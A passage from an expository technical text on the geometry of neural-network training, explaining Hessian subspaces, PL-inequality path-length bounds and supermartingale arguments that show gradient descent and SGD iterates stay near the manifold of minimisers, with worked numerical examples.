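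At larger learning rates, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without mini-batch noise, because gradient descent oscillates across the steep directions at the edge of stability. Training confined to the dominant subspace also stalls in this regime.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier updates to the current one, and Adam both shift more of the movement into the bulk. Song and colleagues measured this with an effective learning rate for each subspace, defined as the distance moved against that part of the gradient divided by that part's length. For plain gradient descent on the transformer, this rate was 0.01 in both subspaces. With momentum, the average over the first 1,000 steps was 0.007 in the dominant subspace and 0.083 in the bulk. For Adam with momentum, the two averages were 0.0004 and 2.66. Across their experiments, training was generally faster when the rate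 in the bulk was higher.

### When the steep directions are the useful ones

In some simple problems, the weights themselves align with the outlier eigenvectors. *High-dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024) proves this for data from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, with linearly independent centres. A one-layer classifier learns to identify each example's cluster, trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. SGD uses each example only once, with a learning rate of order 1/d.

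After a number of steps proportional to d, the weight vector for each class lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its block of the Hessian, computed on separate test data. The part outside this span is small when the clusters are tight and training has run long enough. The proof shows that the weights and these eigenvectors both lie close to the span of the k cluster centres, so the weights lie close to the span of the eigenvectors.

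They prove a similar result for a two-layer network on a problem with four clusters and two classes, where no single straight boundary separates the classes. Here the alignment holds within each layer. When training finds a good classifier, the second layer develops four outlier eigenvalues, not all of which are present at the start. When training settles on a poor classifier, fewer outliers appear but the weights still align with them, so alignment doesn't show that training has succeeded.

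Gur-Ari and colleagues solved an even simpler case analytically, with two classes and one distinct input per class. The Hessian has rank 2, and the gradient always stays in the dominant subspace, so updates restricted to that subspace would be enough for training.

These results are consistent with the projection experiments. In the cluster problems, the same few vectors determine both the steep directions and the useful weights. In the networks that Song and colleagues tested, small-step gradient descent without noise lowered the loss with almost no alignment to the steep directions, so the useful directions must lie largely in the bulk.

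### Low-dimensional paths of predictions

Other work describes a network by its predictions instead of its parameters. For each training image, a classifier assigns a probability to each of C classes. These probabilities add up to one, so n images give n(C − 1) free numbers. The network at any stage of training is then one point in a "prediction space", which has 450,000 dimensions for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

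In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random start. They recorded each run at about 70 moments, which gave 151,407 points after they removed failed models. They then measured how much the predictions differed between every pair of points and looked for a low-dimensional arrangement of the points that preserved these distances.

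Three dimensions preserved 76% of the distance structure, by the study's measure, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. For 792 models trained on ImageNet, the figures were 84% and 96%. On CIFAR-10 test images they were lower, at 63% and 95%. Architecture affected the paths most. Larger networks followed paths similar to those of smaller ones but moved along them faster.

Mao and colleagues call this set of points a manifold, but it is not Γ, which lies in the parameter space of one network. The networks in the study have between 0.3 million and 43.9 million parameters, so they do not share a parameter space. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Mao (2025) gives this as a reason for working with predictions, which can be compared across architectures.

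The two sets also contain different kinds of points. Every point of Γ fits the training data exactly, so all of Γ corresponds to a single point in prediction space. In the running example, the whole hyperbola xy = 1 gives the prediction 1. The paths that Mao and colleagues measured consist mostly of networks that do not yet fit their data. A network could move a long way along Γ without changing its predictions on the training images, though its predictions on new images might change.

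A linear model shows how both sets can coexist. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with fewer examples than parameters. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the vector of errors by I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and K contains the inner products of the training inputs, divided by the number of examples n. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K shrinks quickly if the eigenvalue is large and hardly at all if the eigenvalue is tiny. In real images, text and sound, the eigenvalues of closely related matrices fall off steeply.

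Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, e⁻¹, e⁻² and so on, with η = 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the error has shrunk by a factor of e or more along only nine eigenvectors, so the predictions have moved mainly in about nine dimensions. Doubling the number of steps adds at most one more dimension. Yet with 1,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, Γ is a flat surface of dimension 9,000. The paths spread over more dimensions when the initial weights are large compared with the true ones. The paper concludes that the low dimension comes from the task and its data, not from any limit on what the networks can represent.

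### Which low dimension keeps training near Γ?

Training may also need to move in only a few directions, but these are not necessarily the steep ones. Song and colleagues cite Tao Li and others, who trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 inside a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. Li's group built the subspace from the main directions of movement in sampled training paths. In the valley example, this method would select a direction close to the y axis, whereas the dominant subspace is the x axis.

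*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) selects directions by how a small change in the initial parameters affects the final ones. Training worked well when restricted to about 300 directions along which such changes shrink. When restricted to directions along which the changes carry over almost unaltered, it failed unless the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions. The paper calls the second set of directions the bulk, but it differs from the Hessian's bulk, in which Song and colleagues found that training continues.

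Even if training progresses in only a few directions and its predictions vary in only a few dimensions, neither fact means that the parameters are pulled back towards Γ. The parameters can follow a nearly straight path and still be far from Γ, and moving along Γ does not change the training predictions.

Steep directions do exert such a pull if the learning rate is not too large. But ten steep directions only hold the iterates near a valley floor of dimension D − 10, which is usually much larger than the dimension of Γ. The MLP in the projection experiments has roughly 200,000 parameters and N = 50,000 constraints, so up to 49,990 normal directions may lie in the bulk, together with all the tangent ones. Bulk-SGD cannot lower the loss by moving along Γ, where the loss is constant. For the iterates to stay near Γ itself, they must also be pulled back along these weakly curved normal directions,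 where the return is much slower.

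## Why does gradient descent with small steps not drift away?

The pull back towards Γ is weakest along the normal direction with the least curvature. The constant μ in the PL inequality gives a lower bound on the strength of that pull, and this bound is enough to prove that training without noise stays close to Γ.

A proof that the iterates stay confined has to limit the total length of their path, because a falling loss alone does not stop them drifting away. Rebjock and Boumal give the example L(x, y) = eˣy², whose minimisers form the line y = 0. Suppose an algorithm replaces x with x − y² at every step and keeps y fixed. The loss falls each time, but the distance to the line never changes and the iterates move parallel to it forever.

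### The proof for gradient flow

Suppose the minimum loss is zero and the PL inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL holds along the path. Under gradient flow,

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μL

so the loss falls at least exponentially: L(t) ≤ L₀e^(−2μt), where L₀ is the starting loss.

To bound the path length, we differentiate √L instead of L:

d√L/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2√L) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖

The inequality comes from replacing one of the two factors ‖∇L‖ with its lower bound √(2μL). Since ‖∇L‖ is the speed of the flow, its integral over time is the distance travelled. Integrating both sides gives

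path length up to time t ≤ √(2/μ) (√L₀ − √L(t)) ≤ √(2L₀/μ)

Every unit of distance travelled lowers √L by at least √(μ/2), and √L cannot fall below zero, so the path has finite length. It therefore converges to a single point, where the loss is zero. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas use this derivation in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (2019), and Rebjock and Boumal trace the underlying argument to a 1963 paper by Boris Polyak.

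In the running example, L = ½(1 − xy)², we start at (2, 0.6), where the loss is 0.02. As before, μ can be any lower bound on x² + y², which falls from 4.36 at the start to about 4.15 at the end, so we can take μ = 4.15. The bound is then √(0.04/4.15), or about 0.098. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so we can also solve for the endpoint, which is about (1.974, 0.507), 0.097 from the start.

### Why the inequality is needed only inside a ball

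That calculation used the value of μ along the path, which we do not normally know in advance. A bootstrap argument avoids the problem. Assume the PL inequality only inside a ball of radius R around the starting point, and suppose that

√(2L₀/μ) < R

If the flow ever left the ball, it would first have to reach the boundary. Until then it would be inside the ball, where the inequality holds, so its path would be no longer than √(2L₀/μ). But reaching the boundary takes a path of length at least R. This is a contradiction, so the flow never leaves.

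The flow converges to a point of zero loss inside the ball, which proves that the ball contains a point of Γ without assuming it. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) uses a local PL condition of this kind and proves that gradient descent with a small enough step also converges to a global minimiser inside the ball.

In the running example, we take R = 0.11. The starting point is 2.088 from the origin, so every point in the ball is at least 1.978 from the origin, and the inequality holds with μ = 1.978² ≈ 3.91. The bound on the path length is 0.101, which is less than R, so the flow stays in the ball.

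The same calculation for a general starting point (x, y) shows that a suitable ball exists whenever x² + y² > 4|1 − xy|. No point on the line y = −x meets this condition, as expected, since gradient flow from that line never reaches Γ.

### From flow to steps

Let M be an upper bound on the sharpness in the region. One step of gradient descent then satisfies

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − η(1 − ηM/2) ‖∇L(θₖ)‖²

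The loss falls at every step if η < 2/M. Repeating the calculation with √L gives

total path length ≤ √(2L₀/μ) / (1 − ηM/2)

As η shrinks, this bound approaches the one for gradient flow. At η = 1/M it is twice the gradient flow bound, or √(8L₀/μ), which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove for all η ≤ 1/M. As η approaches 2/M, it grows without limit. In the running example with η = 0.1, the sharpness along the path is at most about 4.48, so the bound is about 0.13, while the total length of the steps is about 0.097.

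The bootstrap also needs more care, because a single step can jump over the boundary of the ball, which a continuous path would have to cross. Rebjock and Boumal use two nested balls and show that no step from the inner ball can leave the outer one, because the gradient is small near a minimiser. For squared error, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that if η is small enough, the next step is never longer than the length bound minus the length of the path so far.

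With these changes, Rebjock and Boumal prove a capture result for every η below 2/M. Any minimiser where the PL inequality holds has a neighbourhood such that, once an iterate enters it, all later iterates stay close and converge to a point of Γ. The run from (2.5, 0.41) with η = ½ does not contradict this, because the sharpness there exceeds 2/η.

The standard proof underestimates how fast the iterates converge. It uses the smallest curvature μ to measure progress and the largest curvature M to measure overshoot, although these belong to different directions. Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, separate the directions by choosing coordinates in which Γ is flat. They prove that the distance to the limit eventually shrinks at each step by a factor arbitrarily close to

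max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηM|)

or by a smaller one. This is the best possible rate for a quadratic bowl with the same range of curvatures. With μ = 1, M = 100 and η = 2/101, the factor is 0.980, compared with 0.9998 from the standard proof, so the older guarantee requires about a hundred times as many steps. In the running example, the only normal direction has curvature 4.15, which predicts a factor of 0.585 at η = 0.1. Over the first three steps the gap |1 − xy| shrinks by factors of 0.566, 0.575 and 0.579.

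### Does gradient descent find the nearest minimiser?

For squared error, we can compare the length of the path with the distance to the nearest minimiser. The loss is ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of errors, and we assume that all singular values of the Jacobian J lie between α and β in the ball. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors, and a positive α means J has rank N.

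The gradient is Jᵀr, which has length at least α‖r‖, so the PL inequality holds with μ = α². The bound on the path length becomes ‖r₀‖/α, where r₀ is the starting error. Moving the parameters by one unit changes the outputs by at most β, so every minimiser in the ball is at least ‖r₀‖/β from the start. Gradient flow therefore ends at most β/α times as far from the start as the nearest minimiser.

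Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a version for gradient descent, under these assumptions:

- The bounds α and β hold in a ball of radius 4‖r₀‖/α around the start.
- Either the Jacobians at any two points of the ball differ by at most α²/(2β), or J changes at a bounded rate as the parameters move.
- The learning rate is at most 1/(2β²), and smaller still in the second case if J changes quickly.

The iterates then converge at a geometric rate to a minimiser at most 4β/α times as far away as the nearest one, and the length of the whole path obeys the same bound. A smaller learning rate reduces the factor to β/α. "Nearly closest" is therefore a strong claim only when β/α is small. In the running example, with the ball of radius 0.11, β/α is about 1.11, but the flow actually ends at a minimiser only 0.02% further away than the nearest one.

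When β/α is large, the bounds can be very loose. In the earlier valley, ½(1000x² + y²), μ = 1 and starting at (1, 1) gives L₀ = 500.5, so the path bound is 31.6. The flow travels less than 2, and the minimum is 1.41 away in a straight line. The bound is loose here because almost all of L₀ comes from the steep direction, while μ is the curvature in the flat one.

Gupta and colleagues prove tighter bounds. Let κ = M/μ. If the PL inequality holds everywhere, the path length of gradient flow is at most √κ times the distance from the starting point to the nearest minimiser, and the path length of gradient descent with η ≤ 1/M is at most 2√κ times that distance. For a quadratic loss, the factor for gradient flow is at most 1 + 2.5√(log κ). With κ = 10⁶, the bound on the factor for gradient flow is 1,000 under the PL inequality and about 10 for a quadratic loss.

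Such an improvement cannot hold for every PL function. Gupta and colleagues construct a high-dimensional one on which the path exceeds the shortest distance by a factor of κ^(1/4), up to logarithms and constants. The coordinates reach their minimum one after another, so the path follows the edges of a cube instead of its diagonal.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also compared error and distance in a four-layer image classifier, trained with squared error on 500 or 5,000 MNIST digits. Their theory suggests that each drop in ‖r‖ comes with a proportionate movement away from the start. With 500 images, the plot of error against distance was a straight line for every layer until the error had fallen to about 20% of its starting value. With 5,000 images, the line bent earlier, at about 40%. They attribute the bend to a worsening ratio β/α. They trained the network with Adam, so the experiment supports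 the general picture but does not test the theorem.

### Very wide networks

To apply these results from a random start, we have to show that J stays well behaved over a large enough ball. Width can guarantee this. Replace the product xy in the running example with a network of m linear neurons,

f = (x₁y₁ + … + xₘyₘ)/√m

and draw all 2m weights from a standard Gaussian. The Jacobian has length ‖θ‖/√m, which is about 1.41 at the start for any large m. Moving the parameters by a distance R changes the Jacobian by exactly R/√m.

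Suppose the starting error is 1 and m = 10,000. The path is then about 0.7 long and the parameter vector has length 141, so the parameters move by about 0.5% of their length. The Jacobian changes by at most 0.007, also about 0.5%. The bootstrap works for any starting error below about √m/2 = 50, and a typical starting error is about 1 or 2. In a wide network, many weights can each move a little and together change the output a lot.

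The same effect occurs in nonlinear networks. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) explains that the second derivatives of the outputs tend to zero as the width grows, so within any fixed ball the outputs become almost linear in the parameters, apart from a constant. Researchers call this the lazy regime. If no two training inputs are parallel, a sufficiently wide network satisfies the PL inequality in a ball around its random start.

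How wide the network must be depends on the proof. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, study networks with one hidden layer, one output and fixed output weights. For a smooth activation and typical data with more examples than input coordinates, their proof needs at least a constant times n² trained weights, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that is on the order of 100 million weights. The iterates then stay within a distance of order √n of the start, while the starting weight vector has length of order n or more. In their experiments, a number of weights proportional to n seemed to be enough.

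### The objection from feature learning

If the Jacobian barely changes, the trained network is close to a linear model whose features were fixed at random before training. Practical networks are valued for feature learning, in which training changes the internal representation of the data, so a proof that works only when this hardly happens may explain little about them. In the MNIST experiment, by the time the error had fallen to a fifth of its starting value, the output layer had moved by 25% of its starting length with 500 images and by 50% with 5,000, far more than in the wide example. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), which proves fast convergence in local PL regions, describes its framework as one sufficient condition, not a general explanation of fast convergence in practice.

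The objection applies to using the PL argument at initialisation. To show that training stays near Γ once it is there, we need the inequality only near Γ. In the running example, gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) moves along the line y = x to (1, 1). The length of the Jacobian grows tenfold on the way, so this run is not lazy. The bootstrap fails at the start, where x² + y² is 0.02 and 4|1 − xy| is 3.96. Once x and y exceed about 0.82, with the loss down from 0.49 to about 0.05, the condition holds and the argument covers the rest of the run.

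A local inequality is also much easier to satisfy than a global one. Kassing and Kruse point out that if a twice continuously differentiable loss satisfies the PL inequality everywhere and grows to infinity in every direction, it has only one minimiser. As we saw earlier, constant rank of the right size is enough for the inequality to hold near Γ. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it holds near the global minimisers of many problems, including some with feedforward networks.

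The local argument does not explain how training reaches the neighbourhood, which may be very small. Suppose the PL inequality and the bound M hold within a distance R of some minimiser, and gradient flow starts at a distance δ from it. The starting loss is at most Mδ²/2, so the path is at most √κ δ long, and the flow stays in the region if (1 + √κ)δ < R. With κ = 10⁶, this requires δ to be less than about R/1000. If μ is 10⁻⁶, the flow bound guarantees a remaining path shorter than 0.1 only once the loss is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Gradient noise is a separate difficulty because a noisy step can raise the loss and the path need not have finite length.

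## How is it proved that noisy iterates stay close?

The path-length argument fails when gradient noise persists, because the iterates keep moving after they reach Γ. In the running example at (2, 0.5), with η = 0.01 and label noise ε = ±1, each step is about 0.02 long. A thousand steps make a path of length about 20, but the iterates usually stay within about 0.1 of the curve. A proof for noisy training therefore has to use the fact that random steps mostly cancel.

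The guarantee for noisy iterates is also weaker. At a constant learning rate, noise that persists on Γ and can be arbitrarily large will eventually carry the iterates out of any bounded region, so the theorems bound the probability of leaving or the time until it happens.

### How far does the noise hold the iterates from Γ?

Close to Γ we can calculate the typical distance. Let u be the signed distance from the curve in the running example, at a point where the normal curvature is λ = x² + y². The output xy differs from 1 by about √λ u, so with the noisy target 1 + ε the error is about ε − √λ u. One step of gradient descent then gives

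u ← (1 − ηλ)u + η√λ ε

The first term is the pull back to the curve and the second is a fresh random push. Suppose ε has mean zero and variance s². In the long run the variance v of u must reproduce itself at each step, so v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²λs². Solving for v gives

v = ηs²/(2 − ηλ)

At (2, 0.5) the curvature is 4.25. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, the variance is 0.0051 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. The average loss, measured against the true target, is ½λv, or about 0.011.

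When ηλ is small, the variance is close to ηs²/2 whatever the curvature. Higher curvature strengthens the pull back towards the manifold, but it also strengthens the label noise in that direction, and the two effects cancel. If the noise instead has the same variance ν² in every direction, the stationary variance is ην²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), which is large where the curvature is small. With η = 0.01, ν = 1 and λ = 0.001, the standard deviation is about 2.2, and the iterates take roughly 100,000 steps to settle into that spread.

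Small displacements in many normal directions can also add up to a large distance from Γ. Suppose each example has one output and SGD uses one example per step, with fresh label noise. For small η, the variance in each of the N normal directions is about ηs²/2. With N = 10,000, η = 0.01 and s = 1, the iterates are about 0.07 from Γ in each direction but about 7 from it overall, if the linear approximation still holds that far out. Averaging over B examples per step divides this distance by √B.

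These are averages at a single step. To show that a run stays close at every step, we need to bound its largest distance from the manifold.

### Stopping times and supermartingales

A stopping time is a random step number that we can recognise when it arrives, using only the run so far. The first step outside a region is a stopping time, but the last step inside it is not, because to recognise it we would have to know that every later step is outside.

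A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers Z₁, Z₂, … in which the average next value, given everything so far, is at most the current value. If the numbers are never negative, the probability that the sequence ever reaches a level a is at most Z₁/a. This bound is called a maximal inequality. It holds because, if we stop the sequence when it first reaches a, the average value at the stopping time is still at most Z₁, but is also at least a times the probability of having reached a.

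*A Local Convergence Theory for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Method* (Ko and Li, 2022) combines these tools in one proof. Let dₖ be the distance from θₖ to a compact (closed and bounded) set of minimisers, and let pₖ be the point of that set nearest to θₖ. The learning rate ηₖ may vary from step to step. The gradient noise has mean zero and total variance at most ν², and the gradient at distance d from the set has length at most Md.

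**Follow the squared distance.** The next iterate is at least as close to the set as it is to the old point pₖ. Expanding the square and averaging over the noise gives

E[dₖ₊₁²] ≤ dₖ² − 2ηₖ⟨∇L(θₖ), θₖ − pₖ⟩ + ηₖ²‖∇L(θₖ)‖² + ηₖ²ν²

The angle brackets denote the inner product. The term multiplying the noise by the displacement vanishes because the noise averages to zero.

**Control its average growth.** The main assumption is that the inner product is never negative near the set, which means that the loss does not push the iterates away from pₖ. Then

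E[dₖ₊₁²] ≤ (1 + M²ηₖ²)dₖ² + ηₖ²ν²

The right-hand side can still exceed dₖ², so the squared distance is not yet a supermartingale. To correct for this, let bₖ be the product of the factors 1 + M²ηⱼ² over all earlier steps j, and define

Zₖ = dₖ²/bₖ + ν² Σⱼ≥ₖ ηⱼ²/bⱼ₊₁

The sum accounts for all future noise. At each step it loses one term, and the first part of Zₖ grows on average by no more than that term. So Zₖ is a supermartingale while the iterates remain in the region.

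The bounds hold only within a distance R of the set, so we freeze Zₖ at the first step where the iterate is outside that region. The frozen sequence is a supermartingale at every step, so the proof needs no assumptions about the loss further out.

**Apply the maximal inequality.** Let S be the sum of all the ηₖ². An exit forces Zₖ to be at least R² divided by the largest bₖ, which is at most e^(M²S). Hence

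P(the iterates ever leave) ≤ e^(M²S)(d₁² + ν²S)/R²

If M = 2, ν = 1, the starting distance is 0.1 and ηₖ = 0.1/k^0.75, then S is about 0.026, and the probability that the iterates ever move more than 1 from the set is at most 4%. The bound rises to 45% for moving more than 0.3 from the set. For 0.15 it exceeds 100% and is useless.

The bound covers an infinite run only if S is finite, which requires the learning rates to shrink fast enough. If they shrink too fast, the iterates may stop before they reach the set, so Ko and Li also require the sum of the ηₖ to be infinite. They show that if the inner product is strictly positive away from the set, runs that never leave converge to a minimiser with probability one. With a constant learning rate, S grows with the number of steps, and the bound becomes useless after about R²/(η²ν²) steps.

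The inner-product assumption holds close to a compact manifold without boundary, such as the sphere of minimisers that weight decay leaves in the linear network. It can fail for a curved piece cut out of a longer manifold, such as the part of the hyperbola from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). The point of this piece nearest to (0.8, 1.26) is its endpoint (1, 1), and the inner product at (0.8, 1.26) is about −0.0004. A gradient step from (0.8, 1.26) therefore moves towards the hyperbola but slightly away from the piece. A proof for a piece of Γ needs another way to stop the iterates from leaving through its boundary.

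### Closing the ends of the tube

To prove that noisy iterates stay close to the set of minimisers Γ, Fehrman and colleagues assume that Γ is smooth near some point θ* and that the Hessian's rank there equals the number of normal directions. They then define a tube around a piece of Γ, containing all points less than δ from Γ whose nearest point on Γ is within R of θ*. They separately bound the probability that a run leaves through the side of the tube, by moving δ away from Γ, and the probability that it leaves through an end, by travelling too far along Γ.

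The learning rate at step k is r/k^ρ, with r small and ρ between 2/3 and 1. Each step averages the gradient over B fresh examples. Below, c is a constant that may differ each time it appears.

For the sides, the proof first shows that runs still inside the tube have a root-mean-square distance from Γ of at most ck^(−ρ/2). This matches the stationary calculation, in which the squared distance is proportional to the learning rate. A run in the inner half of the tube can leave through the side only if its noise is at least of order k^ρ, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of such noise is at most c/(Bk^(2ρ)). A run in the outer half can leave with only moderate noise, which has probability at most c/B, but the probability that a run is in the outer half is at most c/k^ρ. Summing these bounds over T steps gives a total of order T^(1−ρ)/B.

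For the ends, they add up the lengths of the steps. A typical step has length at most

cr(k^(−3ρ/2) + k^(−ρ)/√B)

The first term comes from the pull towards Γ, which is proportional to the learning rate times the distance. Its sum over all steps is finite only if 3ρ/2 > 1, and this is the sole reason for requiring ρ > 2/3. The second term comes from the noise, and its sum grows like T^(1−ρ)/√B. For a run that starts near the middle of the tube, the chance of leaving through an end is therefore at most

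cr(1 + T^(1−ρ)/√B)/(R/2 − 2δ)

Each half of the argument assumes that the run has not yet left by the route the other half rules out, so the two halves are proved together by induction over the steps.

For the random starts and restarts described earlier, let A be the region of starting points, K the number of runs, and B′ the number of fresh examples used to pick the best run. The probability that the chosen run's loss exceeds the minimum by ε or more is at most

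cK/(ε²B′) + [p + c(1/(ε²T^ρ) + T^(1−ρ)/√B)]^K

- The term cK/(ε²B′) covers choosing the wrong run because B′ examples only estimate the loss.
- The constant p, which is below 1, combines the chance of starting outside the tube with the part of the chance of leaving that longer runs and larger batches do not reduce.
- The term 1/(ε²T^ρ) covers runs that stay in the tube but are not close enough to Γ after T steps.
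- The term T^(1−ρ)/√B covers the remaining chance of leaving the tube.
- The power K appears because all K runs have to fail.

For a fixed batch size, the fourth term grows with T, so longer runs need larger batches. T of order ε^(−2/ρ), B of order ε^(4−4/ρ) and K of order log(1/γ) are enough to reach accuracy ε with failure probability γ. With ρ = 0.8, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 316 times as many steps and batches ten times as large, which means about 3,200 times as many gradient evaluations per run.

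The proof may need growing batches only because it adds up step lengths, as if the random pushes all pointed the same way. If the pushes are independent, they partly cancel, so their squares add instead of their lengths, and the typical displacement from noise is of order r√(Σk^(−2ρ)/B). For ρ > 1/2, this displacement stays bounded however long the run is, even with a fixed batch size. The supermartingale argument relies on the same cancellation, so its bound can cover an infinite run.

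The number of restarts is a more serious limitation. It grows slowly as γ shrinks, but it also grows as p approaches 1. If one run fails with probability 0.99, 459 runs reduce the failure probability to 1%. In high dimensions, one run may be far less likely to succeed. A tube that spans a tenth of A's width in each of only ten normal directions fills about one part in 10¹⁰ of A. Fehrman and colleagues show that, with five or more normal directions, SGD still needs far less computation than random search as ε shrinks. That comparison covers only how computation grows with the required accuracy, and the constants may be enormous.

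### What changes if Γ is compact?

If Γ is compact, it has no ends through which the iterates can leave, so a single tube can surround all of it. The end term disappears from the bound, and ρ can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of having to exceed 2/3. The batch size has to grow only like T^(1−ρ) instead of T^(2−2ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the tenfold improvement in accuracy needs batches about three times as large instead of ten times.

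However, Γ is usually not compact in an overparameterised network. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) proves this for networks that can fit the training data together with any target at one further input. The output at that input is continuous in θ and takes every value as θ ranges over Γ. A continuous function on a compact set is bounded, so Γ cannot be compact. Rescaling symmetries also make Γ non-compact, as on the hyperbola.

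### When the noise vanishes with the loss

So far, the noise could persist on Γ, so the iterates could converge only if the learning rate shrank. Mini-batch noise is milder when the network can fit every example exactly. For squared error, the gradient on one example is the error times the derivative of the output. If those derivatives are bounded, the variance of the gradient noise is at most σL, where L is the loss and σ is a constant. Wojtowytsch calls this "machine learning noise" and shows that a constant learning rate is then enough for the iterates to converge.

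The proof adds noise to the descent inequality from the previous section. With curvature at most M and noise variance at most σL,

E[L(θₖ₊₁)] ≤ L(θₖ) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(θₖ)‖² + ½Mη²σL(θₖ)

The PL inequality replaces ‖∇L‖² by at least 2μL. Every term is then proportional to the loss, and the average loss shrinks at each step by at least the factor

1 − 2μη + η²M(μ + σ/2)

This factor is below 1 whenever η < 4μ/(M(2μ + σ)). With μ = 1, M = 10 and σ = 98, the best learning rate is 0.002 and the factor is 0.998. Without noise, the same formula gives a learning rate of 0.1 and a factor of 0.9, so the noise makes the guaranteed convergence about fifty times slower.

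The path-length argument also works under these conditions. A typical step has length at most η√((2M + σ)L), and the loss falls geometrically, so the expected length of the remaining path is finite. The iterates therefore converge to a single point of Γ with probability one. In the numerical example, the expected length is at most about 22√L₀, where L₀ is the starting loss, compared with 1.4√L₀ for noiseless gradient flow.

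If the PL inequality holds only where the loss is below some level ε, a run might leave that region before it converges. The average loss falls while the run is inside, so the loss, stopped at exit, is a supermartingale. If the curvature bound also covers steps that cross the boundary, then by the maximal inequality a run with starting loss L₀ leaves with probability at most L₀/ε. Starting at a hundredth of ε would keep this probability to at most 1%. Wojtowytsch proves a similar result by a longer argument that tracks the accumulated noise. For any δ > 0, a run whose starting loss is low enough stays in the region forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

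With persistent noise of variance ν², the last term of the descent inequality is ½Mη²ν², which does not shrink with the loss. The average loss then levels off at or below

Mην²/(4μ(1 − ηM/2))

In the running example, where μ = M = λ and ν² = λs², this gives the stationary loss of 0.011 calculated earlier.

Wojtowytsch ran SGD 1,000 times on a two-parameter loss with two valleys of different depth, at learning rate η = 0.05. When the noise had the same strength everywhere, the runs formed a cloud around both minima and kept crossing between them. When the noise shrank with the loss, almost all runs were at the deeper minimum after 1,000 steps. With uniform noise and a decaying learning rate, about a quarter remained in the shallower valley. Noise that shrinks with the loss vanishes only where the loss is zero, so it still moves runs out of the shallower valley, where the loss stays positive.

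Label noise violates the noise condition because it makes the gradient noise on Γ nonzero. Cross-entropy satisfies the noise condition but not the PL inequality, because it has no finite minimiser. The bound on the derivatives is realistic only locally, because a deep network's derivatives grow with its weights.

An algorithm can also reduce the noise. Stochastic average gradient (SAG) stores the latest gradient for each training example and moves along the average of the stored gradients. Ko and Li prove that SAG with a constant learning rate converges geometrically to a nearby minimiser, except with a probability that depends on the starting distance from that minimiser and on how much the examples' gradients vary there. Their proof requires an isolated minimiser and a locally convex loss, so it does not cover a manifold of minimisers.

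### How the guarantees compare

An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition for deep neural networks*, extend the ball argument of the previous section to SGD. They assume a local form of the PL inequality and a further condition on the shape of the loss, and prove that, with positive probability, the whole run stays in the ball and converges to a global minimiser.

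Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Łojasiewicz-landscapes*, prove that if the iterates stay bounded, they converge to a single critical point instead of drifting along a connected set of them. The proof assumes an inequality that is weaker than PL and that every analytic loss satisfies near its critical points.

*On the almost sure convergence of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) also proves that the iterates stay bounded. As Wojtowytsch notes, the proof requires the set of parameters with loss below any given level to be compact. A non-compact Γ violates this condition because every such set contains Γ.

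| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehrman and colleagues | Smooth Γ, Hessian of full normal rank, decaying learning rate, growing batches | Best of K runs has loss within ε of the minimum | As small as desired, with enough restarts |
| Ko and Li | Loss never pushes away from the nearest minimiser, finite sum of squared learning rates | One run stays near a compact set of minimisers | At most e^(M²S)(d₁² + ν²S)/R² |
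| An and Lu | Local PL-type inequality and a condition on the loss's shape | One run stays in a ball and converges to a global minimiser | Below 1 |
| Dereich and Kassing | Łojasiewicz inequality near critical points | Bounded runs converge to one critical point | Zero among bounded runs, but no bound on how many are unbounded |
| Mertikopoulos and colleagues | Compact low-loss sets, bounded noise variance, decaying learning rate | Runs stay bounded and approach a connected set of critical points | Zero, but the loss there may be above the minimum |
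| Wojtowytsch | Local PL inequality, noise variance at most σL, small constant learning rate | Loss falls to zero geometrically | As small as desired, if the starting loss is low enough |

The zero failure probability in Mertikopoulos and colleagues' result does not necessarily make it the strongest in this table, because the result allows convergence to any suitable set of critical points, including a poor local minimum. The local theorems specify which set training stays near, but to do so they must allow some probability that training leaves it.

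### How long until the iterates leave?

With persistent noise and a constant learning rate, exit times are often said to be exponential in 1/η. The formula for u shows when this is true. If ε is Gaussian and u starts at zero, then u is Gaussian at every step with variance at most v. The chance of being more than R from the curve at a given step is at most e^(−R²/(2v)). Over T steps the chance of ever being that far away is at most T times as large, so an exit is unlikely until T is of order

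e^(R²(2 − ηλ)/(2ηs²))

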